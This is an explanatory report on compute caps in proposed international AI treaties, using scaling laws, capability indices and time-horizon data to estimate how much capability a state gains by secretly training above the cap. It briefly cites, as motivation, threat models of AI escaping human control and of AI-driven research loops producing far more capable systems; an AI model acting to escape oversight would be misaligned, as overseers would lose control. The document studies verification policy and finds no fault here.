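# How much AI capability extra training compute buys, and what that means for a treaty cap

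## Compute caps and the question of a small excess

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train a single AI model. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements based on such a cap, mostly out of fear that AI far more capable than people could escape human control or upset the balance of power between states. Under any of these agreements, a state might cheat by keeping its declared projects under the limit while training a larger model in secret. Its gain would depend on how far that model exceeded the limit and how much capability the extra computation added.

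How accurate a treaty's inspections must be depends on how much capability a small excess of computation buys. If a model trained with twice the permitted computation is barely better than a permitted one, rough measurements are good enough, and a state has little reason to cheat by that much. If doubling the computation can decide a conflict or start a run of ever faster research, inspection has to be close to perfect, which may not be possible.

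### What training compute is

A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, developers feed it text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), compare its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce it, such as 10^24 FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

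Two things fix the total: the size of the model and the amount of data. The usual rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The computer then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4 FLOP. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12), or about 10^24 FLOP. Many current models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these only the parameters in use count.

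Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large amount of general text. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant or agent, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program or another model scores the attempts. Training compute includes both stages but usually excludes the experiments that precede the final run, and including them can raise the total substantially. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps the main public records of AI compute, counts only the final run in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, but with experiments included it probably used more. A treaty that capped only final runs would let a state use any amount of compute on experiments to find better training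 methods.

### Why an agreement would cap it

Inspectors can't measure how dangerous an AI system is directly, but they can measure training compute as a proxy. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) claim only that the size of a pretraining run is "sometimes a proxy for risk". In their account, its advantage is largely practical. A data center can record what its chips did, and inspectors can check the record. If the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run, the data center has shown that it complied. They add that agreements may one day have to address post-training or inference (running finished models).

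The hardware also makes compute easier to cap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that AI chips are expensive and specialized, and that training a leading model takes thousands of them. Algorithms can't be controlled this way, because they aren't physical objects and people can carry them across borders in their heads.

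A fixed compute cap becomes less effective over time because a given number of FLOP can achieve more as methods and data improve. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods relative to those of a reference date. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that the largest training runs will grow from 1.3 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^28 FLOP by 2028, a factor of 15. Sparser models should double what each operation achieves, raising the growth in effective compute to a factor of 30, though a shortage of training text may reduce that to about 20. Capability depends on effective compute, but a treaty cap would limit only raw training compute, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms.

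### The caps in actual proposals

Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. Their draft imagines a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The two rules fit together because 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, given that each performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in real training.

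Other proposals set the cap much higher. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals and found a stated threshold in four, one of which is the MIRI draft. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets a cap of 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set a cap of 10^27. These two would also require a license from 10^25 FLOP upward and limit computing speed. Aguirre's ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s would let a machine reach 10^27 FLOP in under four months. Under the ceiling of 10^19 in *A Narrow Path*, the same run would take more than three years, so its speed limit would restrict training more than its cap.

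How strict a cap is depends on how much compute developers use now. AI companies no longer publish these figures, so outsiders estimate them. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times article, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP, compared with 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 1.8 × 10^19 for GPT-1 in 2018. OpenAI has given no total for Astra but described it as its largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An overview by Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run, and the LessWrong post gives a figure of 1.3 × 10^27, which it guesses is for Anthropic's Mythos 5. These three figures are within a factor of three of one another, which is tolerable uncertainty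 when the caps differ by a factor of 1,000.

| Proposal | Prohibited above (FLOP) | License or monitoring above (FLOP) | Largest current run (about 10^27) divided by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | about 1,000 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | about 100 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 1 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 1 |

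The two lower caps would forbid runs that are already routine. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Even some models that anyone can download exceed the MIRI limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The caps of 10^27 are almost exactly the size of today's largest runs and would start to restrict developers within months. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

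### The excess ratio

The excess ratio of a state's covert model is the model's training compute divided by the cap. Under a cap of 10^24, a covert run of 2 × 10^24 has an excess ratio of 2x. Ratios of 2x, 10x and 100x cover most of the range worth arguing about. If a developer splits the increase evenly between model size and training data, the 70-billion-parameter model described above grows to about 100 billion parameters at 2x, 220 billion at 10x and 700 billion at 100x.

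An excess over the cap is better expressed as a ratio than as a number of extra FLOP, because the benefit of extra FLOP should depend on the size of the run. An extra 10^24 FLOP doubles a run at the MIRI cap but adds only 0.1% to a run the size of Astra's. A ratio is also convenient because effective compute is the product of the number of chips, their speed, the days they run and the efficiency of the training methods. If a covert team's methods are half as efficient as those of teams working openly, perhaps because it cannot hire or publish freely, its 10x excess shrinks to 5x in effective compute, whatever the cap.

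If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, the advantage gained by exceeding a cap doesn't depend on where the cap is set. Suppose capability is a + b × log10(training compute), where b is the compute slope, the gain in score for each tenfold rise in compute. A model at excess ratio r then scores b × log10(r) higher than a model at the cap. The advantage is about 0.3b at 2x, b at 10x and 2b at 100x, so a hundredfold violation gains only twice as much as a tenfold one.

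A ratio alone doesn't show how much the excess costs or how hard it is to conceal. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a 100x violation is a run of 10^26 FLOP, a tenth the size of Astra's. Under a cap of 10^27, it is a run of 10^29. The largest known data center, which Epoch AI estimates has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, would need more than five years to complete that run at 40 percent of peak speed. In practice, then, a violator could exceed a low cap by a much larger ratio than a high one.

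### Better than what?

The excess ratio compares a covert model's training compute with the cap. A government considering cheating cares about other comparisons, and arguments about small excesses often shift from one comparison to another. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP, a covert run at 10 times the cap uses 10^25 FLOP.

The covert model has ten times the compute of the best permitted model, if someone has trained a permitted model right up to the limit with equally good methods. This is the cleanest comparison, and the formula above applies to it directly.

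The gap between the cheating state's models and its rival's could be almost any size. If the rival stayed well below the cap because it lacked chips or skill, the cheating state would have been ahead without cheating. If the rival also exceeded the cap by 10x, the two violations cancel out. This gap is what matters for military or economic advantage, but it is also the comparison each side knows least about.

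The third comparison is with the best model from before the treaty, and the covert model does poorly on it. The MIRI draft stops new large training runs but lets people keep using existing AI. A covert model trained with 10^25 FLOP has a hundredth of Astra's training compute, so methods would have to become about 100 times more efficient before it matched Astra. Until then, the cheating state has taken a serious risk to build a model worse than the one its rival can legally run. A cap of 10^27 FLOP lacks this protection, because any real excess would produce a model more capable than all earlier ones.

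This cushion does not cover a state that holds the parameters of a pre-treaty model, because the state can train that model further. Koopmanschap and Barten list a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training in the MIRI draft, which appears to address this. A secret 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning on top of a model like Astra would be ten times that limit but would add only about 0.1 percent to the model's total training compute. Whether the violation counts as large or small therefore depends on whether it is compared with the post-training limit or with the model's total.

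### Two arguments about a modest excess

The case that a small violation hardly matters, MARGINAL for short, runs as follows.

1. The excess is a modest ratio, closer to 2x than to 100x.
2. With methods held fixed, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute.
3. The compute slope does not steepen near the cap.
4. A small difference in capability scores is not a strategic difference, that is, one large enough to change what a state can do or how its rivals must respond.
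5. The lead does not compound: a slightly better model does not help its owner pull further and further ahead.

If all five premises hold, a state that slightly exceeds the cap gains only a little capability. The argument needs all five. Without premise 4, for example, premises 2 and 3 show only that the score rises slowly, and a slow rise can still take a model past a threshold that matters.

The opposing case, SIGNIFICANT, attacks the chain at its ends and mostly leaves the logarithm alone.

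6. Some gains are decisive. A model that can just break into a defended network is worth far more than one that just fails, however close their average scores.
7. Some gains compound. A better model speeds up the research that produces the next one.
8. The excess may not be modest.

If either premise 6 or premise 7 is true of the capabilities at stake, even a 2x violation is worth worrying about. Premise 8 instead removes premise 1, but someone who accepts premise 8 still has to show that two or three steps up a logarithmic curve matter. Premise 8 is hard to dismiss, though, because a state that has found a way around the inspectors has no obvious reason to stop at 2x. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out when a state actively conceals them. By the arithmetic above, a site at the low end of that range would pass ten times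 the MIRI cap in about a month.

Part of the disagreement is over the burden of proof. MARGINAL describes how much capability a typical small excess would add. A defender of SIGNIFICANT can accept that description and reply that a treaty has to hold against the unusual case. Scher and colleagues reason this way when they set a low threshold, because nobody knows at what scale of training the most dangerous capabilities appear, and a cap set too high could do enormous harm. They also expect that once AI systems can do AI research, the resulting feedback loop could produce far more capable systems within months or a few years, which is a strong form of premise 7. Their caution is a good reason for a low cap. It is weaker as evidence that going from 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 is itself dangerous, because if the scale at which dangerous capabilities appear is unknown, any one small increase probably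 doesn't cross it.

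## What scaling laws say about prediction error

Both arguments about a modest excess depend on how a model improves as its training compute grows. The best-measured improvement is in predicting text. When developers train language models with more compute, the models' prediction errors shrink along a smooth curve. Researchers call an equation for such a curve a neural scaling law.

### Loss and the shape of the law

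Loss measures a model's prediction error. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that point is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next: 0 if it gave 100 percent, 0.69 if it gave 50 percent, and 4.6 if it gave 1 percent. Researchers average these values over a large body of text and report the result in nats. An average loss of 1.9 nats means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 15 percent.

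The usual law for loss and compute is

L(C) = L0 + A × C^(−α).

C is the training compute in FLOP. L0 is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. The rest, A × C^(−α), is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its scale, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as compute grows. Multiplying compute by a ratio r multiplies the reducible loss by r^(−α), whatever the starting compute.

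Researchers find the constants by experiment, since no theory supplies them. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each one's final loss, and choose the constants that bring the curve closest to the measured points. They then extend the curve to runs too expensive to repeat. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did this with more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In part of their work, they trained models of several sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets. At each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too small cannot represent enough patterns and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has read enough text. Training a model of the size that gives the lowest loss for its budget is called compute-optimal.

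Those nine budgets ranged from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, all below the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring of training would begin under the MIRI draft. A state could therefore fit a scaling law with legal runs before deciding whether a covert run was worth the risk.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published the first widely used scaling laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss was proportional to C^(−0.057), where C is training compute, or to C^(−0.050) after a correction for how many tokens the model processes between adjustments. They also concluded that extra compute should go mostly into larger models: with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Developers followed this advice for two years. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters but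 was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model from their company. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

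Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, which translate tokens into numbers and back. These are a negligible share of a large model, but Kaplan's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and many were tiny, so the omission distorted the curve. When Pearce and Song removed the embeddings from Chinchilla's formula and simulated models of Kaplan's sizes, they roughly reproduced Kaplan's advice.

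Kaplan's compute exponent, 0.057, applies to the whole loss, because that law has no irreducible term, while Chinchilla's, 0.155, applies only to the reducible part. Comparing them directly therefore overstates how much the two laws disagree. On Chinchilla's curve, the whole loss falls at Kaplan's rate at around 4 × 10^19 FLOP, within the range of Kaplan's experiments. By 10^24 FLOP the rate is only 0.017, because most of the remaining loss is irreducible. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their power law could not hold indefinitely, and estimated that it would break down at or before about 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, which happens to be where the MIRI draft sets its cap.

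### The three cases

The fitted Chinchilla law has separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.339 + 410.7 / D^0.285.

To turn this into a law for compute alone, substitute C = 6ND and choose the N that minimizes the loss for each C. The two shrinking terms then fall as the same power of compute, 0.339 × 0.285 / (0.339 + 0.285) = 0.155, and their sum is about 1,075 × C^(−0.155), with C in FLOP. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, who use the law to argue that cheap models will catch up with expensive ones, round it to

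L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

A model trained with the full 10^24 FLOP allowed by a cap then has a loss of 1.904, of which 0.204 is reducible. The table compares it with covert models that exceed the cap, assuming that all the models use equally good methods and divide compute optimally between parameters and text.

| Excess ratio | Reducible loss left | Loss, cap of 10^24 | Typical probability of the right token | Loss removed, cap of 10^24 | Loss removed, cap of 10^27 |
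|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x (at the cap) | 100% | 1.904 | 14.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 2x | 90% | 1.883 | 15.2% | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| 10x | 70% | 1.843 | 15.8% | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| 100x | 49% | 1.800 | 16.5% | 0.104 | 0.036 |

These changes are small. Even a perfect predictor, with a loss of 1.7, would give the right token a typical probability of only 18.3 percent. Training with a hundred times the compute the cap allows closes about half the gap between a model at the cap and that predictor.

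The same formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Gopher and 1.92 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Exceeding the lower cap by 10x reduces loss by slightly more than this gap of about 0.05. One pair of models is weak evidence of how much a given drop in loss improves scores, especially as Chinchilla also had a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. But the comparison suggests that a drop in the second decimal place can be noticeable in use.

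Comparing Gopher with Chinchilla shows how much it matters to divide compute well between model size and training data. On Chinchilla's scaling curve, lowering loss from Gopher's level to Chinchilla's through compute alone would take about 3.3 times as much compute. A state that used twice the permitted compute but divided it as badly as Gopher's developers did would therefore end up with a higher loss than a developer who stayed under the cap and divided compute well.

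Exceeding a cap by a given factor removes the same share of reducible loss at every cap, but a smaller amount when the cap is higher. Raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP shrinks the reducible loss at the cap from 0.204 to 0.070, so every entry in the last column is about a third of the one beside it. Training at 10x the higher cap lowers loss only as much as training at 2x the lower one, though it takes 9 × 10^27 extra FLOP instead of 10^24.

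The scaling law does not imply premise 2 of MARGINAL, which holds that capability rises with the logarithm of compute. The logarithm of the reducible loss falls in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. If a capability score tracks that quantity, each tenfold rise in compute adds the same number of points at any cap, as premise 2 requires. If the score tracks the loss itself, the same ratio of compute adds fewer points as the cap rises, and the case for MARGINAL is stronger than premise 2 makes it. Kaplan and colleagues suggested instead that the loss's distance from its floor might be the more meaningful measure, so that even a small decrease in it could bring a significant gain in quality. Loss data can't show which measure is right, because the choice depends on how much capability a given reduction in loss brings.

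Kaplan's exponent of 0.057 gives a useful pessimistic case if it is applied only to the reducible loss, as Gundlach and colleagues do in one variant of their model. The reducible loss would then fall only to 96 percent of its starting value at 2x compute, 88 percent at 10x and 77 percent at 100x, and halving it would take almost 200,000 times the compute instead of about 90 times. Kaplan and colleagues did not measure this, because their law has no irreducible term. They applied the exponent to the whole loss. Used that way, a 12 percent cut at 10x would remove 0.23 nats from a loss of 1.90, which is more than all the reducible loss that Chinchilla's curve leaves at 10^24 FLOP.

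### How firm the numbers are

The original Chinchilla fit, by Hoffmann's team, contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt 240 of the data points from the colors of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They noticed that Hoffmann's team had reported margins of error so narrow that justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs. The cause was a fitting program that had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed.

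The new fit raises the irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82 and the exponent for training text from 0.285 to 0.366, which raises the exponent for compute to 0.178. With this steeper exponent, a violator's 10x excess removes 34 percent of the reducible loss instead of 30. But the higher irreducible loss leaves less to remove, and the same conversion as before gives a reducible loss of only 0.143 at 10^24 FLOP. The three excesses then remove about 0.017, 0.048 and 0.080 nats, all less than in the table.

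The exponent holds up fairly well against plausible errors in the data. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but that this mattered little. They then deliberately distorted the counts. In one test they added or subtracted the same number of parameters for every model, up to about 40 million, when the smallest model had only 42 million. The irreducible loss then ranged from 1.57 to 1.90 and the exponent for model size from 0.20 to 0.48. If the exponent for text stays near 0.37, the exponent for compute lies between 0.13 and 0.21, and a 10x excess removes between 26 and 38 percent of the reducible loss. Stretching or compressing the differences in size between models changed the exponent more. In the extreme versions, which counted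 a tenfold difference in size as about twofold or as more than a thousandfold, the exponent for model size ranged from about 0.11 to 1.10. By the same arithmetic, a 10x excess would then remove between 18 and 47 percent of the reducible loss, but counting errors that large are unlikely.

Scaling laws are less reliable when extrapolated beyond the runs they were fitted to. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs by the standard method, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When all the curves were extended to 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of that spread arises because the standard method fails to find the best fit, but a better search would not remove all of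 it. On artificial data, the estimates from two fits within 1 percent of the best possible match still differed by a factor of 75.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP is more than 300 times Chinchilla's largest fixed budget, so the warning applies here. A state that fitted its scaling law on small legal runs could misjudge the compute needed for its target by a factor of more than 10, which is larger than a tenfold excess over the cap. The performance gap between a permitted and a covert model is probably easier to predict than the performance of either, because an error in the height of the curve shifts both predictions. The gap is still uncertain, since the competing fits also differ in the exponent and the floor.

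Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of Kaplan's and Chinchilla's equations. On a reduced set of runs from one collection, the new equation cut the error of the furthest predictions from 9.8 to 1.6 on the paper's scale. With all the available runs, it cut the error only from 2.5 to 2.3. Hoffmann and colleagues had already seen a slight bend in their data, with small models following a different trend from large ones.

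Finding a scaling law also takes skill. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. The results depended on how thoroughly they had tuned the training settings, such as how strongly the model adjusts after each batch of text. They saw no law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, but got an accurate one with 256. A weak team may therefore see a poor return on compute where a strong team would see a good one.

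The irreducible loss also depends on how predictable the text is and how it is divided into tokens. When Hoffmann and colleagues tested Chinchilla on separate collections, its loss was 0.34 bits per byte on computer code and 1.11 on mathematics problems. A figure like 1.7 therefore applies only to one mixture of text and one way of dividing it into tokens. The best way to split compute between model size and training data varied less. As compute C increased, the best model size grew as C^0.50 on a set of web pages and C^0.53 on a set of code. These results apply to training on fresh text, because Hoffmann's runs used less than one full pass through their data.

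### What an average leaves out

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and few tokens in ordinary text call for rare knowledge or difficult reasoning. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and acquiring it raises the model's probability for the right token from 1 percent to 90 percent. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045. Training with twice the compute allowed by a cap of 10^24 FLOP lowers the average loss by 0.021, enough for four such skills. The same reduction could equally come from slightly better guesses about punctuation and common names.

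Kaplan and colleagues warned in their first paper that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements." The change can also be uneven across subjects. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and equally well in two, but it did worse in the other four, which included formal logic and college mathematics, even though the scaling law gives it a lower loss. Lourie and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which as few as 39 percent of tasks improved predictably with scale.

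This leaves some room for SIGNIFICANT, because average loss can fall smoothly while particular abilities improve suddenly. The small numbers in the table therefore cannot rule out a decisive sudden gain, but they are not evidence for one either. Gundlach and colleagues guess that most abilities at least improve as loss falls, though they accept that a difference in loss may misrepresent the difference in performance in competitive settings.

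Loss predicts ability better when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with equal loss have about equal abilities, even across different designs and sizes, as long as they learned from the same text. A covert developer has no reason to use the same text as declared projects. It could train mostly on software and reports of security flaws, and its model might then be much better at breaking into computers than a permitted model with the same average loss.

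## The slope of capability against compute

A scaling law predicts how far extra compute lowers a model's loss, but a government considering cheating wants to know what the model will be able to do. The compute slope is a closer guide to that. It is the gain in score for each tenfold rise in compute, with methods and data held fixed. Some researchers give the gain per e-fold rise (about 2.7-fold) because that suits natural logarithms. Multiplying their figure by 2.3 gives the gain per tenfold rise.

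### Why the slope has to come from one family

AI companies improve their methods while they add compute, so a line drawn from an old, small model to a new, large one overstates the gain from compute alone. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* gives an idea of the size of the error. It plots the length of the software tasks that models can complete against their training compute, and finds that the length grew fivefold for each tenfold rise in compute. But the plot mixes several years of models from several companies. Qwen2 72B, for example, used roughly as much compute as GPT-3.5 and completes much longer tasks. With only OpenAI's GPT models included, the growth falls to 3.2-fold, though that figure is based on just four data points.

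Plotting different models together can also hide the effect of compute. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5, but its final training run used less compute, so a line through the two would slope downward.

Comparing models within a family avoids most of this trouble. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trains with the same methods and the same kind of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 family, for example, has versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Differences in ability within a family come almost entirely from scale. Scale is also the difference between a covert model and a permitted one if both developers have equally good methods.

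### One scale for many benchmarks

Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability, because weak models all score near zero on a hard one and strong models all score near 100 percent on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale by assuming that every score follows the same kind of curve:

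score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, and α sets how sharply scores climb around that point. A model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent if α = 1 and 95 percent if α = 3.

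The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models, each with results on at least four benchmarks. A program chose the values of C, D and α that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so the predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if the scale is stretched and every α shrinks to match. Ho's team therefore fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reading, to 0 and its α to 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The fit uses no information about compute or release dates, so it does not build in any link between capability and compute that shows up later.

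The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a continuously updated version of this scale. Epoch AI rescales and shifts the raw values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index has no maximum, and its values are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, so a model's value can change slightly even without new tests of that model. A ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but Epoch AI warns that the things people care about may not increase evenly with the index.

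### The gain in capability units

To find the slope, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line within each family:

C = k × ln(F) + b.

F is the training compute in FLOP, k is the number of units capability rises each time compute is multiplied by e (about 2.72), and b is the quality of the methods. Better methods raise b, which increases capability by the same amount at every level of compute. When two models use the same methods, b cancels, so a model trained with r times the compute of the other is k × ln(r) units more capable.

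Three model families had enough data to estimate a slope, with four models each. The slope was 0.18 for the original LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, an average of 0.168. At that average, training with twice the permitted compute raises capability by 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 units. Training with 10 times the permitted compute raises it by 0.39 units, and training with 100 times raises it by 0.77.

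Ho's team suggests judging such numbers against the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is 1.05 units. A 2x excess yields about a ninth of that step, 10x a little over a third and 100x about three quarters. The 10x gain is close to the gap between GPT-4 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.37 units). The 2x gain is smaller than the gap between o3 and GPT-5 (0.14 units), and the ten best models in the study scored within about 0.2 units of one another. A state that used twice the permitted compute would therefore gain less than the spread among the leading companies' models.

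The ECI's two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are 20 points apart. On Ho's scale, they are 0.84 units apart using the June 2024 version of Claude and 0.68 using the October one. The anchor could be either version, so one unit on Ho's scale equals 24 to 29 ECI points. A 2x excess in compute then adds about 3 points, 10x about 9 to 11, and 100x about 18 to 23.

The same slope of capability against compute can produce a small or a large change in a test score. Suppose a model at the cap scores 50 percent on a benchmark with WinoGrande's α of 1. On the sigmoid, a covert model would score 53 percent with 2x the compute, 60 percent with 10x and 68 percent with 100x. On a benchmark three times as steep, the scores would be 59, 76 and 91 percent. Near either end of the curve, the same gain in capability hardly changes the score.

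### The gain in time horizon

Time horizons are easier to picture than capability units. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons by timing people on a set of software tasks and recording which ones a model can finish.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how the horizon grows with training compute in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. It reports an elasticity of 0.454, which means the horizon is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.454. Doubling compute multiplies the horizon by about 1.4, a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 2.8, and a hundredfold increase by about 8.

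If a permitted model can handle one-hour tasks, a covert model can handle tasks of about 80 minutes with twice the training compute, just under three hours with 10 times as much, and a full working day with 100 times as much. These estimates hold training methods fixed, which makes a large difference. OpenAI's longest task horizon grew nearly as fast as its total research compute between 2018 and 2025, which on its own would suggest an elasticity close to 1.

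Ho's scale gives a second estimate of the elasticity. Ho and colleagues compared their capability values with METR's measurements and found that

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

fits well, with an R² of 0.85. (R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains, so 1 is perfect.) In minutes, the formula gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four minutes and GPT-5 one of about three hours. Multiplying 3.69 by the average slope of 0.168 gives an elasticity of 0.62, so the horizon grows 1.5-fold at 2x, 4.2-fold at 10x and 17-fold at 100x. The formula also supports the conversion to ECI points. It implies a doubling of the horizon for every 0.19 units, or 4.5 to 5.5 points, and Epoch AI observed about 5 points per doubling when it launched the index.

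The predictions from the two elasticities differ by a factor of two at 100x, but most of the gap seems to come from the choice of model families. With only LLaMA 3.1's slope of 0.12, Ho's formula gives an elasticity of 0.44, almost the same as the 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues got from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The older LLaMA families raise Ho's average. Ho's team could not explain the newer family's low slope, but kept it in the average because they had no strong reason to exclude it.

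### Does the line bend?

Premise 2 of MARGINAL requires capability to rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Whitfill and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect this when capability is measured by the logarithm of the time horizon. Time horizons and compute had both grown exponentially at steady rates since 2019. If the horizon depends only on effective compute, and better algorithms come from compute spent on experiments, these rates imply a constant elasticity of the horizon with respect to compute.

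The prediction was tested on 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude in compute. A single slope shared by both families and all the benchmarks explained 90.6 percent of the variation within the groups. But the points level off at the top, where the largest models had shorter horizons than the line predicts.

Part of the reason may be how Meta divided its compute between model size and training data. It trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same 15 trillion or so tokens, far more than is optimal for the smallest. By the Chinchilla formula, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters multiplies compute by 9 but lowers the loss as much as an optimally divided 20-fold increase would. Going from 70 to 405 billion multiplies compute by 6 and lowers the loss about as much as an optimally divided 6-fold increase. The gains from 8 to 70 billion therefore look steeper than compute alone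 would make them. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, the line became straighter and R² rose to 0.949. The elasticity of 0.454 appears to come from this corrected fit, so it applies to a violator who divides compute well.

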